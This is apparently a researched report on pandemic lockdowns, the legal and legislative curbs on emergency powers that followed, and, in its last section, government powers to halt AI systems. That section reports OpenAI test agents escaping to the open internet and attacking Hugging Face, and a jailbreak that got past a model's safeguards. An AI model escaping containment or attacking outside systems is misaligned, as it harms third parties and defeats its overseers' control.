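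By early May, Alameda County officials and managers of Tesla's Fremont plant had spent three weeks planning to reopen it on 18 May, according to KQED's *As Elon Musk Feuds With Alameda County, Tesla Reopens Fremont Plant* (2020). Scott Haggerty, the county supervisor for the area, said the talks had been cordial until the company pressed for an earlier date. On 9 May Tesla sued, arguing that the county could not be stricter than the state, whose order relied on a federal list of essential industries that included vehicle manufacturing. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, threatened to move the company's headquarters to Texas or Nevada. On 11 May he announced that production had restarted and asked the authorities to arrest only him if they arrested anyone.

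State law allowed a fine of up to $1,000 a day or up to 90 days in jail, but the county said it hoped Tesla would comply "without further enforcement measures". The next day President Trump tweeted that California should let the plant open "NOW". Early on 13 May the county allowed full production from 18 May, the date already under discussion, provided Tesla adopted agreed safety measures. Local police would check compliance (Claims Journal, *Tesla, California County Reach Deal to Reopen U.S. Plant Next Week*, 2020). Tesla dropped its lawsuit on 20 May (O'Brien, *Tesla Drops Suit Against Calif. County Over Lockdown Order*, 2020).

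Tesla gained at most a week by defying the order. The county had overridden a powerful and openly hostile manufacturer by keeping it closed for seven weeks. But it did not punish the company for disobeying, and a week of maximum fines would have cost Tesla only $7,000. In KQED's *Tesla Reopens, But Battle Between Carmaker and Alameda County Isn't Over* (2020), Jim Wunderman, head of a regional business group, said that booksellers and florists "don't have the leverage Tesla had with 10,000 employees". Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, called the episode a terrible precedent for the same reason. Both were describing structural power, though Tesla also used instrumental power by suing and campaigning on Twitter.

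Tesla's Fremont plant recorded more than 400 COVID-19 cases between May and December 2020, according to Fox Business' *Teslas’ Fremont factory saw over 400 COVID-19 cases between May, December* (2021). The figure does not show how many workers caught the virus there, or whether the early restart made any difference.

Enforcement against smaller businesses had mixed results. In Minnesota a court order stopped a tavern from reopening in defiance of the rules on 23 May. In Michigan seven hairdressers received tickets for cutting hair on the steps of the state Capitol, but the authorities later dropped the charges.

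### The return of party politics in Europe

Plümper and Neumayer, in *The Politics of Covid-19 Containment Policies in Europe*, tested whether ordinary political differences explained how strict governments were. They used daily stringency scores for 26 European democracies and compared the first wave (25 March to 9 May 2020) with later ones (27 October 2020 to 19 May 2021). As a check, they repeated the analysis using only days when a country's COVID-19 deaths exceeded one per million people. Their model has this form:

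s(t) = a × s(t − 1) + b × P + controls + error

Here s(t) is a country's stringency score on day t, and P is a political characteristic, such as how right-wing the prime minister's party is. The controls include deaths, national income, the population's age and the number of intensive care beds. Because each day's score depends heavily on the previous day's, a small daily effect builds up over time to b / (1 − a).

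In the later waves, a was 0.964 and b for the party's position was 0.105, so moving one standard deviation to the right raised the score by 0.105 / (1 − 0.964), or about 2.9 points. Plümper and Neumayer point out that conservative voters tend to be older and so had more to fear from the virus, which may explain why governments led by the right were stricter. Rules were also stricter where civil liberties were stronger and where the opposition was split among many parties. They were looser where the government was a coalition of several parties and where people trusted one another more.

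Plümper and Neumayer found almost none of these effects in the first wave. They argue this was because nobody yet knew which measures worked, and because governments became more popular whatever they did. By the autumn, countries had tried different approaches, and an opposition party could attack a particular rule without seeming irresponsible.

The contrast between the waves is less sharp than this account suggests. The first-wave estimate for party position implies an effect of about 2 points, not far below the later 2.9, but its standard error was three times as large as the later one. Politics may therefore have had an effect in the spring that the data were too imprecise to detect. There is better evidence that the opposition's role changed, because the estimated effect of a divided opposition reversed direction. Governments' scores also varied more in the later waves, when their standard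 deviation never fell below 9, compared with 7.2 on 1 April 2020.

The study has other limits. Countries' political characteristics barely changed during the period, so its thousands of daily scores amount to a comparison of 26 countries. Its index also covers schools and borders, so it does not isolate disputes over business.

Jahn (2023), in *Politics and corona lockdown regulations in 35 highly advanced democracies*, disagrees about the first wave, finding that left-wing governments locked down faster and harder. When governments began lifting the rules, party mattered less and veto players (people or parties whose consent a government needs, such as coalition partners) mattered more. Both studies nonetheless found that the usual checks on governments had little force at first but later regained it.

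### Governors, parties and elections

American politicians divided along party lines much earlier. *The Political Economy of Early COVID-19 Interventions in US States* (Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt, 2022) covers the 50 states, Washington, DC, and Puerto Rico from March to June 2020. It counts a stay-at-home order or the closure of non-essential businesses as a lockdown. Forty-five of the 52 imposed one, for an average of about 53 days. The other seven all had Republican governors.

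States with Republican governors also tend to differ from other states in ways that affect the case for a lockdown. Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt therefore controlled for how urban and how old each state was, how many of its jobs people could do from home, its early infections, and Trump's share of its 2016 vote. Among states similar in these respects, Republican governors' lockdowns were about 10 to 13 days shorter. Governors seeking re-election in 2020 or 2021 kept theirs in place about 15 days longer. The pattern was the same when the two measured each lockdown by the sum of its daily stringency scores.

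Governors facing an election kept lockdowns in place longer than other governors did. If they had worried mainly about campaign donations, they should have reopened sooner, since donors generally benefit from economic activity. This suggests that in the spring of 2020 a governor gained more by appearing competent against the virus than by pleasing donors. Lobbying may still have mattered. Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt suggest that Republican governors might have been more open to business pressure, though these governors might simply have disliked restrictions.

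Only ten of the 45 states with lockdowns had a governor seeking re-election that soon, so a few unusual states could have produced the result. The causal claim also assumes that a governor's party and election date did not affect how much people cut back before the orders. Google data on workplace visits on 18 March support this assumption. The share of jobs that people could do from home and the Trump vote explained almost 80 per cent of the differences in visits between states, and the governor's party and election date added little. The pattern may differ outside the United States. Pulejo and Querubín, whom the study cites, compared countries and found weaker restrictions where presidents faced re-election.

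### The reopening protests

Protests against the American lockdowns began in April 2020. On 15 April about 20,000 people, by a state police estimate, blocked the streets around Michigan's Capitol, most of them in cars. By 1 May people had demonstrated in more than half the states, though usually in crowds of a few dozen to a few hundred. Conservative groups organised most of the protests. Many protesters said they wanted to go back to work.

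President Trump encouraged protests against the lockdowns. On 17 April, the day after the White House published its own guidelines for a gradual reopening, he tweeted calls to "liberate" Michigan, Minnesota and Virginia, which all had Democratic governors. On 30 April, protesters carrying guns entered the Michigan Capitol.

The protests had little visible effect on Michigan's rules. Governor Gretchen Whitmer extended the state of emergency, and the lockdown lasted about ten weeks, until 1 June, compared with a national average of less than eight. Other governors eased their rules around the time of the protests, but infections were also falling. Most Americans disagreed with the protesters. In a survey in early May, 67 per cent supported closing non-essential businesses.

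The president's support probably mattered more than the size of the crowds. It made compliance a test of party loyalty and gave owners who defied a governor hope of backing from Washington, which Tesla received in May.

In Europe, protest groups became active in early summer. Plümper and Neumayer report that protests were most likely when infections were low but rules were still fairly strict. Mainstream opposition parties later took up some of the same complaints.

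### How the costs and the danger changed

Governments had tightened restrictions in March as the danger grew, but in early summer they kept many of them in place even as deaths in the 26 European countries fell almost to zero. A bar owner could not tell whether the closures or the season had brought deaths down. If the closures had worked, they had also relieved the hospital crowding that once made them easy to defend.

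The costs also kept growing. A firm that had spent its savings and borrowed during the first closure had less money left for the second. De Wit and colleagues cite a German experiment in which the length of a lockdown reduced acceptance more than its extent or flexibility did.

The restrictions also harmed some groups more than others. COVID-19 mainly threatened the old and the sick, while the restrictions did the most harm to the young, to parents, and to people who worked face to face with customers. A retired homeowner lost less from a restaurant closure than a 25-year-old waiter did, and gained more protection. In the Dutch surveys, older people were more supportive of the stricter measures, which fits this pattern.

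People may also have become used to the deaths. The evidence for this is weaker, because support could recover when the danger returned. *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence* (Gootjes, de Wit and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 20,475 people in the Netherlands between December 2020 and March 2022. Support for most measures fell until September 2021, rose that November, and had fallen again by March 2022. These changes broadly followed the severity of the epidemic and the strictness of the rules.

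### Fatigue and its rivals

The most common explanation for the decline is pandemic fatigue, which the World Health Organization defines as a gradual loss of motivation to follow protective advice. Gootjes and colleagues note that concern about fatigue was used several times in 2020 as a reason to delay or loosen British restrictions.

The best evidence for fatigue comes from *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale*, which used surveys of 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany. Those who reported more fatigue also reported following health advice less. In an experiment with 1,584 people, the researchers manipulated demotivation and found that it lowered the intention to comply. *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support* reports that Jørgensen and colleagues surveyed eight countries and found that fatigue grew with time and with stricter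 rules, but also when the epidemic became less severe.

Gootjes and colleagues reasoned that if fatigue were the cause, support and compliance should have declined steadily for every kind of behaviour. Instead, support recovered in late 2021, compliance was mostly stable, and more people got tested when they had symptoms. This is a strict test, since someone can tire of avoiding friends without tiring of wearing a mask. *Cohort profile*, which describes the same Dutch project, however, reports that support declined for all measures over two years and did not seem to follow hospital admissions. Fatigue plausibly explains why people gave up the most burdensome behaviours, but it is a poor reason to assume that the public will soon stop following rules in general.

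Loss of trust in the government is another explanation. In May 2020 the British public learned that Boris Johnson's adviser Dominic Cummings had broken lockdown rules, and Johnson refused to dismiss him. *Social norms, social identities and the COVID‐19 pandemic* reports that trust in the government to provide accurate information about the pandemic fell by 19 per cent over six weeks. But the article also reports that people who did not identify with Cummings or the government were more likely to comply, because they saw his behaviour as an example to avoid.

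The epidemic's course may also have caused distrust. *Public trust in the Government to control the spread of COVID-19* found that around New Year 2021, when cases were highest, only 28 per cent of respondents in England had at least a fair amount of trust in the government to control the virus. By late March, with cases low and restrictions starting to ease, the figure was 44 per cent. *The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity* followed individuals in four democracies and found that their support for the political system fell as the pandemic burdened them more.

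Some of the decline was a reasonable reassessment. Once most vulnerable people had a vaccine, the same closure saved fewer lives, so opposing it was a different judgement in mid-2021 than in March 2020. But vaccines cannot explain the earlier decline, because American support for distancing had already dropped by July 2020. Vaccines did not clearly reduce compliance either. *Adherence to infection prevention measures and vaccine uptake among pregnant women* cites a British study that found no drop after vaccination. By the summer of 2020, people had another good reason to question the strictest rules, because they could see that Denmark and Norway, with fairly mild rules, had far fewer deaths than Sweden.

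Business pressure seems to have had more effect on particular rules than on public opinion. Employers' complaints loosened Italy's regional rules slightly, and Tesla restarted production early. Plümper and Neumayer found that richer countries kept stricter rules in the later waves, and suggest that these countries could afford to pay firms enough to overcome their resistance.

The best general explanation is probably that support and compliance changed with the danger of the virus relative to the burden of lockdown. This accounts for both the summer protests and the recovery in Dutch support. Partisanship explains more in the United States, where governors of different parties acted differently even in the first wave.

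### Critics who rejected the lockdowns outright

Some critics saw the loss of support as a late recognition that the measures had never been justified. In October 2020 the Great Barrington Declaration, a statement written by academics, proposed "focused protection", which meant shielding vulnerable people while everyone else returned to normal life. *Neoliberalism and the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Joppke, 2026) argues that earlier epidemic plans had relied on similar targeted measures, and that governments confined whole populations for a disease that was dangerous mainly to the old and the sick.

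Joppke equates focused protection with mitigation, the milder policy that the Imperial College researchers had judged inadequate. He distrusts their projections because Neil Ferguson, the lead author, had greatly overestimated deaths in earlier outbreaks. But the researchers' main assumptions about COVID-19 held up, so this objection is weak when applied to March 2020.

The criticism is stronger for the later closures. Joppke cites about 4,000 pages of internal records that a whistleblower leaked in 2024 from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency. In Joppke's account, the institute's experts repeatedly suggested softer rules and doubted the value of closing schools, but politicians kept the rules stricter. German schools were closed for a total of 38 weeks.

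Joppke also argues that governments and much of the political left suppressed dissent by treating critics as unscientific or extreme. If so, some of the opposition that appeared in the autumn of 2020 may have existed earlier, among people afraid to voice it. That could help explain why agreement among politicians ended so quickly. It explains public opinion less well, because British support in March 2020 was too high for many people to have been hiding objections, unless they also hid them from pollsters.

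## How courts and legislatures cut the powers back

In the United States, opponents of the closures also turned to the courts and state legislatures. They lost most of the lawsuits, but within about two years governors in nearly a third of the states had less emergency power than in March 2020. Many of the new limits apply to every later emergency, including those unrelated to disease.

### A thousand lawsuits

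Individuals, businesses and religious organisations filed more than 1,000 lawsuits against American pandemic measures. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, and two colleagues found 112 rulings from March 2020 to March 2023 in which the challenger won at least one claim, according to Stanford Health Policy's *US Court Rulings Constrain Public Health Powers During COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024). The success rate was therefore about 11 per cent at most, and the total includes cases about evictions, masks and vaccines as well as closures.

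Most of the challengers who won in court argued either that an order restricted worship or that an official had exceeded the powers the legislature had granted. Churches did well because judges applied their toughest standard to general limits on gatherings, as if those limits had singled out religion. Businesses had no comparable right, so the argument about official powers was more useful to them. Florida used it successfully against the federal rules for cruise ships.

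One federal judge ruled in 2020 that Pennsylvania's closures violated the constitutional guarantee of due process. An appeals court suspended that ruling within weeks and later vacated it. By Schwab's count, only one of the thousand lawsuits, in Michigan, permanently removed an emergency power.

### Wisconsin's lockdown order

On 16 April 2020 Andrea Palm, the head of Wisconsin's health department, extended the state's lockdown to 26 May. She ordered residents to stay at home and closed every business she had not classed as essential. Offenders faced up to 30 days in jail, a fine of $250, or both. Her first lockdown order, in March, had relied partly on the governor's emergency declaration, but this one relied only on the department's own powers under the state's communicable disease law. On 21 April the Republican-controlled legislature asked the state's highest court to strike down the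 new order.

On 13 May 2020, the Wisconsin Supreme Court struck down the state's stay-at-home order by four votes to three. *Wisconsin Legislature v. Secretary-Designee Andrea Palm* (2020) gives two reasons, the first of which is procedural. A Wisconsin agency must follow a set process involving the legislature before it issues a "rule", which the law defines to include any "general order of general application". Palm argued that an order about one outbreak, for a limited time, was not of general application. The majority disagreed, relying on an earlier case about flood-plain zoning.

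The second reason is that the order went beyond the disease law itself. That law lets the department take "all emergency measures" to control communicable diseases, but the majority held that these did not include confining everyone to their homes, forbidding travel and closing businesses.

The ruling took effect immediately and left only the school closures in place. Governor Tony Evers said the rule-making process could take weeks, by which time it might be too late, according to the ABA Journal's *Wisconsin Supreme Court strikes down state stay-at-home order issued by health official*. Some local governments acted sooner. Dane County, which includes the state capital, adopted most of Palm's order as its own, the law firm Axley noted.

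The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2020) points out that the decision did not rest on a constitutional claim. The legislature could therefore have given the department the missing power by amending the law. The majority also said the case did not concern the governor's own powers. Several business groups filed briefs, including the Tavern League of Wisconsin and the state's manufacturers, but the court recognised no right to trade. Bar owners could reopen because the legislature had won a dispute with the executive over procedure.

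### Michigan and Missouri

Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, could use two emergency laws. A 1976 act ended an emergency after 28 days unless the legislature extended it, while a 1945 act let one last until the governor declared it over. In April 2020 Whitmer asked legislators for 70 more days, but they extended the emergency only until 30 April. On that day she ended the emergency under the 1976 act and immediately declared it again, while keeping the 1945 declaration in force.

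Three medical practices and a patient waiting for a knee replacement sued over a ban on non-essential procedures, and a federal judge asked the Michigan Supreme Court to rule on the two laws. All seven justices agreed in *In re Certified Questions from the United States District Court* (2 October 2020) that Whitmer could not use the 1976 act after 30 April. Four of them also struck down the entire 1945 act.

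Those four relied on the nondelegation doctrine, under which a legislature may not hand its lawmaking power to the executive. Justice Stephen Markman reasoned that the more subjects a delegated power covers and the longer it lasts, the more precise its standards must be. The 1945 act let the governor issue orders "to protect life and property" for as long as the governor thought the emergency lasted. It required only that the orders be "reasonable" and "necessary", and Markman held that these words gave no real guidance.

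Chief Justice Bridget McCormack replied that courts had previously used the doctrine only against laws that contained no standards at all. The 1945 act also required a public emergency and a threat to public safety, and she considered these standards as precise as the subject allowed. Precedent favours McCormack, since Michigan's courts had never used the doctrine to strike down an entire statute, and courts in Kentucky, Pennsylvania and Connecticut rejected similar arguments. But her standards govern when an emergency can begin and what the governor can do in it. Markman's strongest point was that the governor alone decides when it ends. Schwab notes that the justices divided entirely along party lines.

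Whitmer would probably not have had to defend the 1945 act if she had let the emergency lapse on 30 April. The court refused her request to delay the ruling's effect until 30 October. The state's health department then reissued many of the restrictions under a separate public health law and closed indoor dining again in November. Michigan's restaurants therefore gained little from the ruling, although later governors lost the broader of their two emergency laws.

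A Missouri ruling affected work unrelated to COVID-19. In November 2021 a county judge held that local health departments' pandemic orders violated the state constitution. The attorney general did not appeal, and told the departments to stop enforcing any order based on the invalidated regulations. St. Clair County then halted its investigation of a daycare outbreak of respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of lung infections in infants, according to *Engaging Community-Based Organizations to Address Barriers in Public Health Programs*.

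### What the legislatures changed

In the 2020 and 2021 sessions, state legislators introduced more than 750 bills to limit governors' emergency powers. Schwab counts fifteen states that restricted their governors by statute or constitutional amendment. Michigan brings the total to sixteen, home to about 43 per cent of the American population. The count is probably low, because it omits Arizona and Virginia, though Schwab cites new time limits in both. ChangeLab Solutions' *Consequences of COVID-Era Judicial Decisions & Public Health–Related Laws* uses a broader measure and finds at least 25 states that curbed the powers of public health officials.

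In other states, the veto protected the governor's emergency powers. Republican legislators in North Carolina argued that these powers were meant for short events such as hurricanes, but the veto limited their ability to curb them, according to *An evaluation of North Carolina science advice on COVID-19 pandemic response*.

Some of the new laws limit how long a governor can use emergency powers without the legislature's approval. Others ban particular measures, however serious the emergency. Several states passed both kinds.

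| State | Time limits and legislative control | Bans on particular measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Emergencies end after 21 days unless the legislature extends them | |
| Kentucky | 30 days unless the legislature extends | Limits on closing businesses |
| Montana | 21 days unless both chambers extend | Local governments may not restrict access to businesses |
| Ohio | 90 days; a legislative committee can rescind orders | |
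| Texas | | The governor may not restrict business operations |
| Indiana | | No stricter rules for religious services than for other essential services |

Fourteen states also barred their governors from changing firearms rules in an emergency. Schwab writes that no governor had tried to do so, although several had closed gun shops.

Business interests had some part in these laws. In January 2021 the American Legislative Exchange Council, which brings together conservative state legislators and companies, published model wording that required emergency orders to be "narrowly tailored", though its publication does not show how many states used it. Legislators also heard directly from constituents who had lost jobs or closed shops.

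Pennsylvania's legislature had to change the state constitution to limit the governor's emergency powers. Governor Tom Wolf vetoed about a dozen bills against his restrictions in 2020, and the state's supreme court had ruled that he could also veto a resolution ending the emergency. A constitutional amendment needs the approval of two successive legislatures and then the voters, but not the governor. On 18 May 2021 voters approved two amendments, each by about 52 to 48 per cent. These cut the length of an emergency declaration from 90 days to 21 and let the legislature end one without the governor's approval. Legislators used the new power within weeks to end the COVID-19 emergency.

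Kentucky businesses lost in the state's supreme court but soon won relief from the legislature. Early in 2021 legislators overrode Governor Andy Beshear's vetoes to impose the 30-day limit and to require him to get the attorney general's consent before suspending a statute. They also ended the COVID-19 closures and barred new ones for businesses that followed the "least restrictive" federal guidelines. Beshear sued and a lower court blocked parts of the laws, but in August 2021 the supreme court let them take effect.

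### Overcorrection or a return to elected assemblies

Schwab calls these changes "shortsighted" and sees them largely as partisan retaliation by legislators who had lost the argument over pandemic policy. Most states have part-time legislatures, which cannot manage a fast-moving crisis. Some legislatures also represented voters poorly. Democrats won 54 per cent of the vote for Pennsylvania's legislature in 2018 but only 46 per cent of the seats. Only about 22 per cent of registered voters took part in the primary that approved the amendments. Voters could have removed governors whose closures they resented, but they re-elected nearly all of those who stood.

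Republican legislators' dislike of the restrictions probably explains more of the cutbacks than their rivalry with Democratic governors does. In 2021 Republicans controlled the legislature in fourteen of Schwab's fifteen states, but they also held the governorship in eleven of those. Only Kansas, Kentucky and Pennsylvania had the combination Schwab emphasises, a Republican legislature facing a Democratic governor. Ohio's Republican legislators overrode the veto of a Republican governor, Mike DeWine, and New York's Democratic legislators took back powers they had given to a Democrat, Andrew Cuomo.

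Defenders of the new laws say these laws return lawmaking to elected assemblies. Luke Wake, a lawyer who represented closed businesses, made this case in the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 214* (2022). One of his clients, an indoor mini-golf business in Fresno, California, stayed shut for more than a year, apart from about two days. Wake argued that legislatures could meet by autumn 2020, so there was no longer any excuse for one person to make all the rules. Legislators debate in public, so an owner could have asked them why cinemas could open when a family entertainment centre could not.

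David Carrillo, a constitutional lawyer at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that people of all parties object to executive power mainly when they dislike how it is used, so the real disagreement was about policy. Wake agreed that this was often true, but saw it as a reason for firm rules that apply no matter who is in office.

Wake's argument is persuasive for a closure in its seventh month. It supports regular votes on which businesses must stay shut, and Schwab also wants legislators to be able to cancel individual orders. Wake's argument gives much less support to a law that prevents a governor from closing anything in the first week.

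### Disabling a power or constraining it

Schwab distinguishes laws that disable an emergency power from laws that constrain it. A disabling law stops the government from responding, for example by setting a very short automatic time limit, letting legislators cancel orders without passing a law, or banning some measure completely. A constraining law lets the governor act but makes them answer for it, for example by reporting to legislators or facing an automatic special session. Schwab accepts time limits of 60 to 90 days with a simple way to renew them, but considers limits of 10 to 30 days disabling.

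Under the 21-day limit, Wolf could have declared Pennsylvania's emergency on 6 March 2020 and closed businesses on 19 March, but he would have needed a vote by 27 March. With cases rising fast and the closures popular, legislators would probably have agreed. They could also have ended the emergency in June, when both chambers voted to do so. The amendment would therefore have affected how long the closures could last far more than whether they could begin, so it seems more of a constraint than Schwab allows.

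England's experience supports this reading, since the 28-day limit on unapproved regulations did not stop ministers from keeping many businesses shut for months. But a British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, whereas in Pennsylvania either chamber can end an emergency by not voting. Short limits are more dangerous where legislators rarely meet. Schwab imagines a Montana wildfire that is still out of control after 21 days, when the state's part-time legislature cannot gather enough members to vote.

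The Texas law is a much clearer case of disabling. Schwab, citing a 2023 survey by Davis and colleagues, reports that it took away the governor's emergency authority to restrict business operations and left that decision to the legislature alone. Texas legislators normally meet for 140 days every other year, and they were not in session in March 2020. Under such a law, the governor would have had to call them back and wait for a bill before closing any bars, when even a week's delay was harmful. The ban would still apply if a virus were far deadlier, or if a governor wanted to shut a data centre after an AI accident.

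The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for states to adopt, proposed a compromise in 2023, the Model Public-Health Emergency Authority Act. The act sets time limits, requires governors to report the evidence for their orders, and lets people challenge those orders in court. After a declaration expires, the governor must wait at least 15 days before declaring a similar emergency. Schwab considers this wait impractical and objects that the act gives legislators no direct role. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, criticized the act as a severe threat to individual liberty. No state legislature has taken it up.

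### Powers in other countries

Courts elsewhere were also reluctant to overturn restrictions. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court listed 880 virus-related proceedings in its March 2021 annual report. It rejected many because the state had a duty to protect life, according to *Proportionality, Evidence and the COVID-19-Jurisprudence in Germany*. In Australia, a court dismissed a challenge to Melbourne's night curfew because the official who signed the order had considered it justified. *Public health ethics* criticises the court for not asking whether the evidence supported that belief.

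Few of these governments lost powers as American governors did. In England, most of the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act had expired by 2022, but the 1984 law that ministers had used to close businesses stayed in force. Japan gained power over businesses through its new fines. In December 2021, the Australian state of Victoria moved pandemic decisions from a health official to elected ministers and required them to publish their reasons. Its new law also lets the premier renew a pandemic declaration every three months, with no overall limit.

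Germany has been slow to review its pandemic measures. Heudorf and Gottschalk, two former leaders of Frankfurt's health authority, wrote in *Public health authorities in Germany during the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* (2026) that an evaluation was still pending. They think that officials imposed extensive restrictions without following the existing pandemic plan.

The United States probably differs from these countries in large part because it forms governments differently. In a parliamentary system, ministers usually control the majority that would have to vote to reduce their powers. American states elect governors and legislators separately, so a legislature can take powers away from a governor without bringing down its own government.

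## Powers to suspend AI, and the first uses of them

In 2021, American legislators limited what governors could close, but Congress has passed no law on who could shut down an AI system. State AI laws require companies to report, assess or disclose risks, but do not let officials halt anything, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026). The federal government has nevertheless used export law to force one company to withdraw its most advanced models.

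### What a halt physically requires

A company trains an AI model by running a very large computation on specialised chips. This produces the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. Smaller rounds of post-training then adjust the model's behaviour. The company can publish the weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can run a copy, or keep them on servers it owns or rents and let customers send requests. Running a finished model is called inference. A government could try to stop training, publication or customer access, or it could shut down the data centres that all three depend on.

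*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures that could help with a halt and rates how ready the technology for each was. All three researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. They rated 15 measures high (no technical obstacle remained), 12 medium and 8 low (not even a working prototype existed). The ratings vary depending on what the government wants to stop.

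| What the government halts | What it must be able to do | Technical readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Training of new models | Find large data centres, inspect them and restrict their chips | High for inspections and controls at the data centre; low for controls built into the chips |
| Publication of weights | Forbid it, and protect the weights from theft | High for limits on publication; medium for security |
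| Access to a model on a company's servers | Limit who can use it, or make the company turn it off | High |
| Use of copies on personal computers | Monitor or restrict ordinary hardware | Low |

Most of these measures depend on knowing where the chips are. Manufacturers and distributors could already report their shipments, but Barnett and colleagues warn that tracking will get harder the longer governments wait. A government could also stop production of new chips, since only a few dozen advanced factories make them. Other countries could confirm by satellite that a factory had shut. Stopping production would slow the development of future models but would not stop existing ones.

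The ratings are preliminary estimates and cover only technology. Inspecting a data centre is technically easy, for instance, but a foreign government may refuse to let the inspectors in.

In a separate discussion of emergencies, Barnett and colleagues say that shutting down a dangerous system is fairly simple if it is running only in known data centres. If it has spread to personal computers, it may be impossible to stop, and the remaining options to research include cutting power to parts of the electrical grid. They also think world leaders may act only after AI has done substantial harm. In that case, governments would deal with the emergency first and then set up worldwide monitoring of AI chips, with strict limits on training.

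An incident in July 2026 showed how hard it can be to identify the AI system that needs stopping. During an internal test of hacking ability, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) found a way to communicate with one another and reached the open internet. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, an official with authority to halt the agents would not have known which company to order to stop them.

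### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, whether in the United States or abroad. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone the same day. Its other models stayed available.

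The letter was what export officials call an "is informed" letter, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Such a letter tells a single company that it now needs a licence, and it takes effect without public consultation. The government had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never applied export controls to the use of an AI model.

The government gave national security as its reason but published neither the letter nor its evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the directive applied to foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes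 that the letter also didn't explain which military uses the models made possible.

Most of what the public knows about the evidence comes from the two sides' accounts. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that got past Fable's safeguards. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other companies' models could also find.

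Anthropic later tested this, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model the company tried could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it named the models, including some from competitors, so outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat them. If the results are right, withdrawing Fable did little to keep this ability from foreign attackers, since one of the other models, Kimi K2.7, is Chinese.

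### Whether the order was lawful

The legal dispute is about whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. A customer in Toronto who sends Fable a question gets an answer but does not receive the model's weights. The Commerce Department had treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and had said that potential access to a technology did not by itself count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

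The government's best reply is probably that a foreign competitor can copy many of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Rozenshtein also thought that dangerous answers might count as controlled technology, and called the legal framework "facially plausible", but wrote this the day before Bloomberg printed the letter, which restricted the models as a whole rather than particular kinds of answer. Harvard Law Review's view that the order's legal basis was new and uncertain is therefore more convincing.

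Whether or not the directive was legal, it overrode Anthropic's public opposition. Anthropic had the means to resist, since it was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts over a decision to label it a supply-chain risk. But it obeyed within hours, called the matter a misunderstanding, and negotiated instead of suing. The earlier dispute makes the government's motive harder to judge. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order after the Pentagon had already shut Anthropic out.

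### What the withdrawal cost, and how it ended

One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, did sue. The Californian company, which makes software for lawyers, depended on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, and described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It argued that a company could never regain the ground it lost to competitors during a suspension. The order also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

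The government does not appear to have compensated Anthropic or its customers. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing a single report in Forbes, says Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who had upgraded their subscriptions between 9 and 14 June if they cancelled by 20 June. Subscribers who stayed had expected to use Fable at no extra charge until 22 June. When it came back, they could use only half of their weekly allowance on it, at first for one week. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Extends Claude Fable 5 Access To July 19 Amid User Backlash* reports that Anthropic extended that period after complaints.

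The controls ended in stages. Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the letter. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and staff and computing power to test them.

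Other companies had to take the directive into account. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying that the government had asked it to, and on 8 July Axios reported that officials had approved a wider launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a frequent critic of the administration, argues that such requests are voluntary in name only once the government has punished a company for refusing one. OpenAI might have accepted the delay anyway, since it had agreed to government testing as early as 2024, but it had also just seen a competitor lose its best products, which gave it good reason not to refuse.

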